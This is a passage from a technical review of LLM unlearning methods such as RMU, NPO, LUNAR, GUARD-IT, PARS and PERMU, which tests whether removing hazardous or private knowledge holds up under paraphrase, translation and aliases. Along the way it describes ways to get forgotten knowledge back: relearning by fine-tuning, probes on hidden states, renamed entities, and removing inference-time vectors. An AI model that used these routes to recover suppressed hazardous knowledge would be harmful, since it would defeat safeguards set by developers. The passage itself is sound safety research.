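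Liu and colleagues compared unlearning on one wording with unlearning on several, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices. With several wordings, the share of targets for which the model stopped giving the old answer rose from 65.7% to 71.5% on WMDP and from 68.2% to 74.9% on RWKU. General performance fell by only half a point in each case, but the model still gave the old answer for more than a quarter of the targets. The scores aren't broken down by wording, so they don't show how much of the gain came on wordings outside the forget set.

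Their full method then estimates the gradient for the whole model from the gradient for the small matrices. It scored 86.5% on WMDP, compared with 82.3% for the exact full gradient on the target example. An approximation would not normally outperform the exact gradient, so the paraphrases may explain some of the difference.

### A forget set with only one sentence pattern

Yoon and colleagues vary the sentences mainly to prevent benign relearning, the return of forgotten content after harmless fine-tuning. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, attributed this to shared topics, because text about Harry Potter restored more forgotten Harry Potter trivia than text about wizards in general. But BLUR's fine-tuning sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores during training, most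 of the difference disappeared. Even mock-Latin filler text restored about as much trivia as text about Harry Potter.

They then separated topic from sentence structure on TOFU. After Llama-2-7B had unlearned ten invented authors, they tried to recover its answers to questions asking for an author's full name. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same ten authors. A second set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. Syntactic similarity here means

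$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, and |s| is a string's length. The same-form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-author set. In one comparison, fine-tuning on the same authors restored no names at all, even after 47 steps. Fine-tuning on the same question form restored 80% of them after 23 steps.

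The explanation goes back to the loss. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of an answer as a whole, which falls whichever tokens become less likely. TOFU's answers mostly begin by repeating the question ("The full name of the author born in ... is"), and only the last few tokens contain the name. Yoon and colleagues tracked the ratio

$$\text{Loss ratio}=\frac{\text{average loss on template tokens}}{\text{average loss on name tokens}}$$

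and found that it rose throughout unlearning. The model was mostly losing the template. When they supplied the opening of the answer and left out only the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly about 90% of the time. Ordinary questions had made the model look as if it had forgotten, because it could no longer produce the words that lead up to the name.

With paraphrased questions in the forget set, the ratio settled near 1. The completion test recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none after that. The model also lost less of the knowledge it was meant to keep, because it needed fewer steps to forget. The average of three scores on the remaining TOFU authors was 0.31 with paraphrases, which is still poor but nearly double the 0.16 without them. On real authors, the average was 0.49 with paraphrases and 0.40 without.

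This is the best evidence that too little variety in the forget set makes unlearning fail, but it covers only ten authors, and the relearning tests used the original questions, so they are only indirect evidence about paraphrase. TOFU is also unusually repetitive. Yoon and colleagues tested a less uniform case, a passage from a biochemistry review in WMDP's forget set. They replaced its technical terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "stalactites", and fine-tuning on the resulting nonsense restored nearly all of what the model had forgotten about the passage. However, the nonsense version still named the enzyme that the test questions were about, so it shared more than sentence structure with the original.

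### The model's other likely answers

A forget set can be too narrow in its answers as well as in its questions. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had undergone NPO which language an author in the TOFU dataset writes in. It replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the reference answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, so by the usual scores the model had forgotten the fact, even though it still gave it in a shorter sentence.

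They call the cause the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one answer raises others, and the answers that gain most are those that were already likely. Suppose the model can begin its reply to the Veyra question with "Lun" (probability 0.40), "She" (0.30) or "Her" (0.20), with 0.10 left for all other tokens. One step of gradient ascent changes the tokens' scores in proportion to these amounts:

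- "Lun": −0.60
- "She": +0.30
- "Her": +0.20
- all the others together: +0.10

"She" gains most, and "She works for Lunaris Prism" gives the employer away just as well.

Their remedy is to suppress what they call the model's beliefs, meaning the answers it would otherwise give with the most confidence. The token-level version, BS-T, replaces the single target token with a mixture. Let e be the target token, q the model's own probabilities over its k most likely tokens (rescaled to add up to 1), and λ a weight between 0 and 1:

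$$t=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)e,\qquad L_{BST}=\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\sum_i\sum_v t_i(v)\log P_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here i indexes the positions in the answer and v indexes the vocabulary. With k = 3 and λ = 0.5, the score of "She" in the example rises by 0.13 instead of 0.30. In this simplified step, the alternatives fall only if λ exceeds the total probability of the top k tokens, which is 0.9 here. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, where all the scores depend on shared parameters, the likely alternatives fell steadily along with the target.

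The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples whole answers in which the model has high confidence and adds them to the forget set. On an 8-billion-parameter model asked to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, BS-S raised the combined score for forgetting and usefulness from 0.53 with NPO to 0.60. At 10%, the two methods were nearly equal, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64. On WMDP, BS-S lowered accuracy to 26% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity, close to guessing, and kept MMLU accuracy at 54%, compared with 44% for NPO. RMU did about as well, with 29% in biology, 27% in cybersecurity and 55% on MMLU.

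This work supports the idea that one target string is too small a sample of what the model must unlearn. But every sampled answer responds to an original question from the forget set, so the method covers new phrasings of the answer but does not ensure that unlearning extends to new phrasings of the question.

### When the forget set itself is rewritten

A finding in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* seems to count against all this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model reword each text in the forget set while keeping its meaning, and the same unlearning methods worked about as well on the reworded set as on the original.

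| Method and test | Score | Before unlearning | Original forget set | Rewritten forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on WMDP biology | Removed knowledge (%) | 63.9 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| RMU on WMDP biology | MMLU (%) | 58.1 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| NPO on Harry Potter | Removed knowledge | 59.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO on Harry Potter | Permitted knowledge | 66.9 | 57.2 | 50.7 |

The two RMU models also got mostly the same WMDP questions wrong, with an overlap of more than 93%. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the rewriting kept most of the words that carry the meaning. They had a language model mark the most important terms in each biology text, and 94.5% of these remained after the rewriting. Unlearning on those terms alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full text, and hiding a random 30% of the tokens made little difference. They conclude that the methods respond to meaning rather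 than surface wording.

It would be easy to infer that RMU and NPO resist paraphrase, but the experiment changed the wrong side for that. Write A(F, Q) for a model's accuracy on questions Q after unlearning with forget set F. Wang and colleagues found that

$$A(F,Q)\approx A(F',Q)$$

where F′ is the rewritten forget set. Resistance to reworded questions Q′ would require

$$A(F,Q')\approx A(F,Q)$$

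and the first statement does not imply the second. Suppose unlearning had made a model fail only on the exact questions in Q. A(F, Q) and A(F′, Q) would then both be low, whatever happened on Q′. A patient who responds equally well to two brands of a drug has not shown that the drug works on a different disease.

The result is also compatible with what Yoon and colleagues found. The research papers in WMDP's forget set already vary in sentence structure, and replacing each text with one paraphrase adds no variety. TOFU's name questions, however, nearly all have the same form, and Yoon and colleagues reworded them into many forms. Wang and colleagues do show that unlearning doesn't depend closely on the exact wording of the forget set, at least when the technical terms stay the same. A translation would also change many of those terms.

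### RMU: sending hidden states to a random place

If meaning matters more than wording, a developer could directly change how the model represents meaning. On this view, a model that leaks knowledge under a paraphrase still has that knowledge in its hidden states, and training on more rewordings only blocks more of the ways to elicit it. Yoon and colleagues' completion test can also support this view, since the names were still in the model.

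RMU, the method published with WMDP, was an early attempt to act on hidden states. It has no target answer and takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the model. Draw a random vector u and multiply it by a constant c.
2. Run a text from the forget set through the model and read the hidden states M_θ(x) at that layer.
3. Measure the squared distance between these states and c·u.
4. Run a text from the retain set through both the current model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure the squared distance between their hidden states.
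5. Adjust the parameters to reduce both distances, and repeat.

With M₀ for the original model's hidden states, R for the retain set and γ for the weight on it, the loss is

$$L_{RMU}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|M_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|M_\theta(x)-M_0(x)\|^2$$

In two dimensions, suppose the hidden state for "Veyra" is (3, 1) and c·u is (6, 8). The squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58, and training moves the hidden state towards c·u. The later layers then receive a vector unrelated to her employer. They can't turn it into "Lunaris Prism" or any other phrasing of that answer, so the squeezing effect is weaker.

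RMU's unlearning should extend to a reworded text if that text's hidden states at the chosen layer are close to the original's. The loss doesn't enforce this closeness, because it measures distances only for texts in the forget and retain sets. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' tests, in which 14% of LPF facts still leaked under paraphrase.

Yoon and colleagues found that, in unlearned models, the hidden state at the last token of a question depended more on the question's form than on its subject. Questions about other authors that shared the form of a forgotten question were much closer to it than questions about the same author in a different form. This is unsurprising at the last token, where the model prepares the start of its answer, and states at earlier tokens or layers might depend more on the subject. But a method that displaces whatever lies near the original question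 could, at the wrong layer, affect similarly phrased questions about other subjects instead of rewordings of the original.

### LUNAR: sending hidden states towards "I don't know"

An RMU model tends to write gibberish about what it has forgotten. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, choose a more useful destination, the region of hidden states from which the model says that it can't answer. They find this region with reference prompts. These are either harmful requests that the model refuses or questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries. The difference between the average hidden states for the reference prompts and for the forget set F gives an unlearning vector:

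$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{ref}|}\sum_{x\in D_{ref}}a(x)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}a(x)$$

Here a(x) is the output of one layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Shen and colleagues then train only the block's last weight matrix, so that the output becomes a(x) + r for forget-set prompts and stays at a(x) for retain-set prompts. Because the matrix is a linear map, this is a regression problem with an exact solution, although gradient steps take less compute in practice. They choose the layer by looking for replies that resemble an apology for not having the information rather than a refusal on grounds of harm.

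The LUNAR paper tested its method on PISTOL, a benchmark of contracts between invented companies, and used GPT-4 to paraphrase the questions. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap between the model's reply and the correct answer.

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.012 | 0.025 |

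PISTOL's correct answers are short, often just a date, so at these scores few answers can have leaked. This is a good result, and most work in this area lacks such a direct test of reworded questions. But the scores are averages over questions, not worst-case leak rates, and Shen and colleagues did not run the same test on any rival method. Any faithful paraphrase also has to keep company names such as "Wnzatj SAS", so the model may have learned to apologise whenever one appears. That would be enough to pass this test easily, but it would be little use against hazardous knowledge that has no such label.

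### Gated redirection at inference

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and redirect the hidden states while the model is answering. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GUARD-IT. Beforehand, a small separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each forget-set document into a vector. GUARD-IT sorts the documents into clusters and stores the average hidden state that each cluster produces in an early layer of the main model. When a question arrives, the encoder compares it with the clusters. If no cluster has a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 to the question, the model answers as usual.

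If some do, GUARD-IT averages their stored states into a vector p and removes the part of p that points in the same direction as m, the average state for permitted text:

$$v=p-\frac{p\cdot m}{\|m\|^2}\,m$$

It rescales v to a typical length for hidden states, giving v̂, then subtracts a fraction α of it from the current hidden state h and restores the original length:

$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h-\alpha\hat v\|}$$

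The hidden state therefore changes direction but keeps its length. If α = 0.2 and v̂ is perpendicular to h with the same length, the hidden state rotates by about 11 degrees.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, this lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results are slightly better than RMU's. Turani and colleagues also report that the method is invariant to paraphrase. That is plausible for the gate, because the encoder is trained to place texts on the same topic close together whatever their wording. But in their attack tests the gate opened for only 86% of the undisguised forget-set questions, and the unmodified model answers the rest. Even if the encoder treated paraphrases exactly like the originals, the gate would miss them at the same rate. The gate also takes text as input rather than the main model's hidden states, so how well it works in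 other languages depends on the encoder, which was trained mainly on English.

Turani and colleagues say that GUARD-IT doesn't remove anything from the model. Anyone with the weights can drop the stored vectors and get the original model back, so it is a safeguard only for models that a company runs on its own servers.

### Probes on hidden states, and training against them

A fact can disappear from a model's output but remain in its hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's last step, a matrix W that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. Suppose one direction v in the hidden state records Veyra's employer, and moving along v adds the same amount to every token's score. Converting the scores to probabilities cancels this equal addition, so the output doesn't change, but a different matrix could still read the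 fact from the hidden state.

They prove a general version. Let S be the sensitive fact, Z the next token and C the text so far. Let μ_S be the average position along v for each value of S, and let ε be the largest change in any token's score for a unit step along v, after subtracting a change common to all tokens. Under some assumptions about the noise in the hidden state, the information that the output gives about the fact satisfies

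$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

With ε = 0 the output reveals nothing, however much information about S the hidden state contains.

To look for such leftovers in real models, they attach a probe to each layer. Earlier probes for unlearning chose among fixed options, while theirs is a new copy of the output matrix that generates free text. They train it on 80% of the forget-set questions and test it on the other 20%. After NPO, a model gave 2004 as the year of a party mentioned in a news article, while a probe three layers before the end produced the correct year, 2005. They found the same pattern for nearly every method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Despite its good reputation, RMU leaked more to the probe than the other two methods tested on WMDP biology, even though it had the lowest multiple-choice score (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO). But a probe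 also learns from its training questions, and on TOFU those can concern the same author as a test question. Its score is therefore evidence of leakage only if it exceeds the same probe's score on a model that never learned the facts.

Their own method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains the model against these probes. If φ stands for the probes' parameters and L_probe(θ, φ) for their average loss on the forget set over the chosen layers, the objective is

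$$\min_\theta\Big[L_{forget}(\theta)+\alpha L_{retain}(\theta)-\beta\min_\phi L_{probe}(\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

where α and β are weights. The inner minimum finds the probes that read the forgotten text best, and the outer one changes the model so that even those probes do badly. Latent adversarial training has a similar structure, but there the adversary perturbs the hidden states, whereas here it changes the reader.

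On TOFU, 26.7% of answers implied the fact to be removed before unlearning, compared with 18.6% after NPO, 17.4% after RMU and 13.0% after PARS. PARS also answered more permitted questions than NPO. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, the leak score was still 73.7% for PARS, against 75.9% for NPO. RMU scored 96.7%, higher than the original model's 84.3%. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so this score probably includes some lucky guesses.

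PARS helped more against relearning on MUSE's news articles. After fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set, the model trained with PARS scored 26.8 for repeating articles word for word, and the one trained with NPO with SAM scored 41.3. The PARS score is 35% lower, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%. Its score for knowledge of the articles' content was about 10% lower, but the text gives 19%.

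Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test paraphrases or translations in their main experiments, and their theorem doesn't predict leaks under either. An ordinary user can't attach a new output matrix in place of the existing one, W. If the direction v doesn't affect W's output, that is true for every prompt, so a rewording whose final hidden state also records the fact along v would reveal nothing. A rewording can leak the fact only if its final hidden state records it in another direction that does affect W's output. Probes can detect information that remains in the model, but finding out whether rewording leaks it requires testing reworded questions.

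### What each view predicts

The two views make different predictions about a model that has unlearned each fact in English. The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments above.

| New wording | If coverage of wordings decides | If hidden states decide |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | Leaks fall as the forget set gains more varied sentences, and are most frequent for sentence patterns far from any in it | One wording per fact is enough, provided the paraphrase and the original have similar hidden states at the layer that unlearning changed |
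| Translation | English paraphrases help little, and the forget set needs examples in the other language | Leaks stay rare where the model processes both languages in similar hidden states, and return where it doesn't |
| Unseen question form, such as four options after training on open questions | The fact leaks unless the forget set has examples of that form | The fact stays hidden, because the form of the question doesn't change what the model has lost |

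An experiment can separate the two views by changing one thing at a time. Adding paraphrases to the forget set while keeping the method fixed tests whether training on rewordings helps. For smoothing, this means comparing noise alone with noise plus paraphrases. Switching from NPO to RMU or PARS while keeping a single English wording tests whether acting on hidden states helps. Translation is a harder test for both approaches, and multilingual forget sets show whether training on more languages can overcome the added difficulty.

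The two views would overlap if a model trained only on English paraphrases also stopped leaking in Spanish. Direct coverage could not explain this, because the forget set would have contained no Spanish. The varied wordings would probably have forced training to change something they all share. Training on rewordings would then be a way of changing the representations, and the practical question would be which method preserves more permitted knowledge.

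## Does smoothing around the original prompt reach a paraphrase?

Both rival views assume that smoothing around the original prompt leaves some rewordings uncovered. A defender of smoothing could reply that noise training changes parameters that every wording uses, so its effect might extend well beyond the perturbation radius. To test this, we need to know how far a paraphrase is from the original prompt and how a model unlearned with noise responds to reworded questions.

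### The distance between a prompt and its paraphrase

If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Which company has Ainsley Veyra worked for since 2019?" has ten tokens, and "Name the firm that has employed Ainsley Veyra since 2019." has eleven. With 4,096 numbers per token, the first prompt is a list of 40,960 numbers and the second a list of 45,056. Lists of different lengths can't be subtracted, so the distance between them is undefined until someone decides which tokens to compare.

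The distance depends on that decision. The earlier figure of about 3.2D, where D is the distance between the embeddings of any two different tokens, was calculated by aligning the prompts at the left and ignoring the unmatched token. If they are aligned at the right, "since" and "2019" match, and the distance is √8 × D, or about 2.8D. Averaging the embeddings within each prompt avoids the choice but discards word order, so "Lunaris Prism employs Veyra" and "Veyra employs Lunaris Prism" would be at distance zero.

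Smoothing methods avoid this problem because they only perturb the original prompt's vectors. But a perturbation, however large, doesn't change the number of tokens. The Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change within the radius, therefore doesn't apply to a paraphrase with more or fewer tokens than the original.

A later layer allows a better definition. The model computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which is a single vector however long the prompt is. With h_ℓ(x) for that vector at layer ℓ, the distance between a prompt x and its paraphrase x′ is

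$$d_\ell(x,x')=\|h_\ell(x)-h_\ell(x')\|$$

Two wordings that are far apart at the embeddings may be close together at this point, because the model has had many layers in which to combine the words. The number alone says little, since hidden states are longer in some layers than in others. A more useful figure compares it with the distance to x⁻, the nearest question that the model should still answer:

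$$\kappa=\frac{d_\ell(x,x')}{d_\ell(x,x^-)}$$

A radius can include the paraphrase and exclude the permitted question if κ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. Asking the original question about a colleague of Veyra's moves the prompt's embeddings by about 1.4D, so κ for the embeddings is between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on how the prompts are aligned. Yoon and colleagues found that the last token's hidden state in unlearned models depended more on a question's form than on its subject, which suggests that κ may also exceed 1 for that hidden state.

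### Smooth to radius 1, with the paraphrase at distance 6

Suppose someone has settled on a definition of distance, under which the smoothing extends to radius 1 and the paraphrase lies at distance 6. Let the probability of "Lun", the first piece of "Lunaris Prism", depend on the distance d from the original question:

$$P(d)=0.9-0.89\,e^{-(d/3)^2}$$

| Distance from the original question | Probability of "Lun" |
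|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 (edge of the smoothed region) | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 6 (the paraphrase) | 0.88 |

Unlearning has lowered the probability that the model assigns to Veyra's employer around the original question. Within radius 1 of that question, the probability rises by less than 0.1, so the smoothing has worked as intended. At the paraphrase, the probability is almost 0.9, its value before unlearning.

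A developer could try to extend the smoothing to radius 6. Keeping the probability of "Lun" below 0.11 within that radius would require a local Lipschitz constant of about 0.017, a sixth of the value that would suffice at radius 1. On the same scale, with the prompts left-aligned, the question about Veyra's colleague is about 2.7 from the original prompt, so the larger region would contain it.

The example shows only that a model can be smooth around the original prompt and still leak the answer to a paraphrase. In a real model, unlearning may suppress the answer over a wider region than the one where training added noise, since the paraphrase passes through the same parameters. Measuring the width of that region requires tests on reworded questions.

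### Noise, paraphrases, or both

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took 50 harmful questions with answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety research dataset, and had an uncensored version of Llama 2 reword each pair 100 times. After discarding refusals and badly formed replies, they had 50 rewordings of each pair. The rewordings vary a good deal in length. For one topic, the questions average 89 characters with a standard deviation of about 19, and the answers average 601 with a standard deviation of about 123.

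A separate sentence-embedding model placed the rewordings of a target in one cluster, which confirms that they are about the same thing. Developers train such models specifically to group texts by meaning, so the clustering doesn't show that the rewordings are close together inside the models to which Xu and colleagues later applied unlearning.

They fine-tuned several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the 50 targets, the 2,500 rewordings and 2,450 other examples. Then they unlearned a target without including its rewordings in the forget set. They compared eight methods:

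- gradient ascent, with either of two retain terms
- NPO, with either of the same two terms
- training on random answers, alone or with either term
- task vectors, which find the change in weights that extra training on the target would cause and subtract it from the model

The score for a target x is the average ROUGE, or word overlap with the reference answer, across its set S(x) of 50 rewordings:

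$$K(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{(q,a)\in S(x)}\mathrm{ROUGE}\big(\text{model's answer to }q,\ a\big)$$

They measured this before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after unlearning. If unlearning covers the rewordings, the last score should return to the first.

On Llama 3.2 1B, seven of the eight methods brought the scores below their level after fine-tuning, but not down to their level before it. The eighth pushed them below that earlier level, and the model lost its basic ability to answer such questions. The paper presents these scores in charts without exact values, so the size of the leak is hard to judge, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect on the rewordings as minimal.

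That was a demanding test, because the model had learned the content from 51 texts and the unlearning method was given only one of them. In an easier version, the model was fine-tuned on the targets but not on their rewordings, which were used only as test questions. The scores again ended up between the two earlier levels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to remove similar samples from the training data, but this training data contained no rewordings of the targets. More likely, the model had learned something from one wording that it could use to answer others, and unlearning that wording removed only part of what it had learned.

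They then added Gaussian noise ξ to the hidden states h of the forget-set text, with a weight γ:

$$\tilde h=h+\gamma\,\xi$$

The forget loss stays the same, but the model computes its output from the noisy states. This directly lowers the probability of the old answer at random points around the original prompt, which is a simple way to try to widen the region where the model is unlikely to give that answer. Just in Time unlearning instead penalises the difference between clean and noisy outputs.

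Noise alone did not work. The rewordings still scored well above their level before fine-tuning, and the result was highly sensitive to γ. (The caption of the relevant figure claims success for every variant, including this one. The text contradicts it, and cites the noise-only chart as evidence of the difficulty with γ, so the text is the better guide.)

When the forget set also included paraphrases of the target, scores on the rewordings were nearly identical to those before fine-tuning. This held for both methods tested on the 1-billion-parameter model and both tested on the 3-billion-parameter model. Three of these four combinations also had a retain term. On general tests such as CommonsenseQA, the models did about as well as those unlearned without these additions.

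It would be natural to conclude that noise and paraphrases work well together, but the experiment has a gap:

| Forget set | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | Rewordings still score high | Rewordings still score high |
| Target and paraphrases | Not tested | Scores close to those before fine-tuning |

Comparing the two results with noise suggests that the paraphrases helped. Xu and colleagues did not test a forget set with paraphrases and no noise, so it is unclear whether the noise helped too, and the paraphrases may account for the whole improvement. Even the paraphrases' contribution is slightly uncertain, because the method calls for weaker noise when they are present, so the two variants may also differ in noise strength. The training paraphrases may also closely resemble the test rewordings. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by having different models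 write the two sets, but Xu and colleagues describe no such precaution.

This is reasonable evidence for training on rewordings. The only result that isolates noise as a way of reaching a paraphrase is negative, and it comes from a single small model.

### How well thirteen methods forget rephrased questions

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang and colleagues used their benchmark, UGBench, to compare a wider range of 13 methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimisation, each with and without retain terms. They also developed their own noise-based method, PERMU. The table gives the length-corrected probability of the correct answer, as a percentage, after Llama-2-7B had unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors.

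| Model | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these authors | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

Gradient ascent and NPO had barely removed the answers even for the original questions, so these figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods erase only the exact wording in the forget set. Much of this weakness comes from the learning rates, which Wang and colleagues adjusted so that all the models kept a similar level of general performance. The scores are lower on the rephrased questions probably because fine-tuning had tied the exact answer to the exact question, so the answer would have been less probable under a new wording even before unlearning.

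The failure they describe does occur in individual cases. After unlearning with ULD, a method that subtracts the output of an assistant model, a model named the wrong genre when asked what one TOFU author was known for. It correctly answered French literature when asked, "For which genre of literature is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti best recognized?"

PERMU's lead on rephrased questions is large but depends on how much the model has to forget. With 1% of the authors in the forget set, the probability of the correct answer fell to 14.8%, about the same as the 15.5% for a model that had never seen those authors. With 10% in the forget set, the probability was 38.0%, compared with 12.1% for a model that had never seen them.

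### How PERMU uses noise

PERMU perturbs only the words that name the subject of a question. Wang and colleagues chose these words by measuring how strongly a change in each token's vector affects the model's loss. Across the three datasets, the subject's name was roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as influential as other words. For the Veyra question, the method would take these steps:

1. Find the tokens for "Ainsley Veyra" and add random noise to their embeddings.
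2. Run the model on the clean question and on the noisy one, and record the probabilities for the next token in each case.
3. Subtract a fraction C of the clean probabilities from the noisy ones.
4. Train the model to match the result when it sees the clean question.

In symbols, with x for the clean question and x̃ for the noisy one, the target for each token v is

$$t(v)=P_\theta(v\mid\tilde x)-C\,P_\theta(v\mid x)$$

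Suppose "Lun" has a probability of 0.90 for the clean question and 0.05 for the noisy one, because the noise makes the name unrecognisable. "Cor", the start of the false answer "Corvane Optics", has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10. With C = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, the targets are −0.04 for "Lun" and 0.099 for "Cor". Training therefore makes "Lun" less likely and a plausible wrong answer more likely.

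PERMU uses noise in the opposite way from smoothing after unlearning, which spreads forgetting from the original prompt to its noisy copies. In PERMU, the model fails to recall the answer when given the noisy copy, and training transfers that failure to the original. Just in Time unlearning also moves the original's output towards that of its noisy copies, but PERMU corrupts only the name and leaves the rest of the question intact.

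A variant without vector noise supports this reading. Wang and colleagues misspelled the subject's name by deleting, changing or adding letters. When the model had to forget 1% of TOFU, this lowered the probability of the answers to the original questions to 4.6%, compared with 16.3% for ordinary PERMU. At 5% and 10%, the two versions were about equal on that measure. So PERMU only needs some way to stop the model identifying the subject of the question, not a small region around the prompt.

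### Rephrased questions and aliases

If PERMU works by weakening the link between a name and its facts, it should do well on rewordings that keep the name and badly on those that replace it. TOFU's questions need the author's name to identify the author, so a paraphrase normally keeps it. The question about Al-Kuwaiti is typical, since its paraphrase changes nearly everything except his name.

PERMU's lead was smaller on Harry Potter questions, which mention several characters and were reworded by GPT-4. Its ROUGE score on the rephrased questions was 69.9 (lower is better), compared with 84.4 for the best other method and 41.1 for a model never trained on the forget set.

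The third dataset, ZsRE, includes an alias test with 73 questions to forget. In one, "Prince Charles" becomes "Charles Philip Arthur George". The table shows ROUGE and the probability of the correct answer, both in per cent, after Llama-2-7B unlearned the questions with the usual names.

| Model | ROUGE | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 50.4 | 17.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 64.8 | 48.8 |
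| Task vectors | 85.9 | 79.6 |
| NPO | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| PERMU | 88.2 | 79.6 |

PERMU was no better than task vectors here, and the model still gave most of the answers. Instructing the model to behave as if it knew nothing about the subject worked best, perhaps because the instruction can apply to either name if the model has learned both. But this method doesn't change the weights, and it had the lowest general performance in the test.

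The contrast with TOFU suggests, but doesn't prove, that PERMU's success depends on the name. The datasets differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues give no scores for the original ZsRE questions, so PERMU may have failed to remove those facts at all. The model that never trained on the forget set also has identical scores, to two decimal places, on the alias test and on a different test with 96 reversed questions, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

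A cleaner experiment would use one set of facts throughout. A researcher could teach a model that Ainsley Veyra writes as A. V. Thorne, check that it answers questions under both names, and unlearn only the questions about Veyra. Comparing a paraphrase that keeps "Veyra" with one that uses "Thorne" would isolate the effect of changing the name. The same doubt applies to LUNAR's results on invented companies.

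A chemical can have a common name, a systematic name, an abbreviation and several brand names, as aspirin does. A user can also describe a procedure by its purpose without naming it. An unlearning method that only makes a model fail when a particular name appears would look robust on most paraphrase benchmarks but offer little protection against hazardous questions that avoid that name.

### A method with neither noise nor paraphrases

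Some methods might carry over to paraphrases without any help from noise or extra wordings. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, change the order in which training handles forgetting and retention. With L_f and L_r for the ordinary training losses on the forget and retain sets, their method first takes a few steps to increase

$$\Phi(\theta)=L_f(\theta)-\beta\,\cos\big(\nabla L_f(\theta),\nabla L_r(\theta)\big)$$

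A higher L_f means that the model predicts the forget-set answers less well. The cosine term discourages changes that would affect both sets in the same way. The method then takes one step to reduce

$$L_r(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|^2$$

which restores permitted knowledge while the second term holds the model near a point where Φ has levelled off. The two stages repeat, with ρ growing each time.

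The test used paraphrased questions and a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned 5% of TOFU. Scores are averages of three runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Forget quality on paraphrases | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.56 |

OFMU had the highest forget quality and the second-highest utility. Its lead over NPO in forget quality is 0.03, which is also the standard deviation for each method, so three runs aren't enough to show that OFMU forgets better. The gain in utility is more convincing.

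These scores are useful only for ranking the methods in the table. In the paper's main results, forget quality for gradient ascent on the same 5% of TOFU is about 10⁻¹¹⁹, which can't be on the same scale as 0.21. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's appendix defines forget quality as a fall in accuracy or likelihood on the forget set, whereas TOFU uses a p-value. In another of their experiments, which used random forget sets and apparently the same scale as the paraphrase test, OFMU scored 0.41 and NPO 0.38. If the scales do match, paraphrasing lowered neither method's score. That is hard to reconcile with NPO's sharp drop on rephrased questions in *TULIP*, so this version of the score may not detect leaks under paraphrase.

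### Do extra wordings in the training data help or hinder?

The way a model first learned the facts may also affect what unlearning can reach, though two papers seem to disagree about how. Xu and colleagues found that a target was harder to unlearn if the training data also contained rewordings of it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that facts were easier to unlearn if the model had learned them from several paraphrases.

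Wu and colleagues used two datasets of invented facts. One has 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 people, and the other is based on TOFU. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a single description of every fact and another copy on several descriptions, with three paraphrases for each fact. Then they used gradient ascent or task vectors to make the models unlearn some of the facts. The forget set contained the exact training texts, one new description of each fact, or several new ones.

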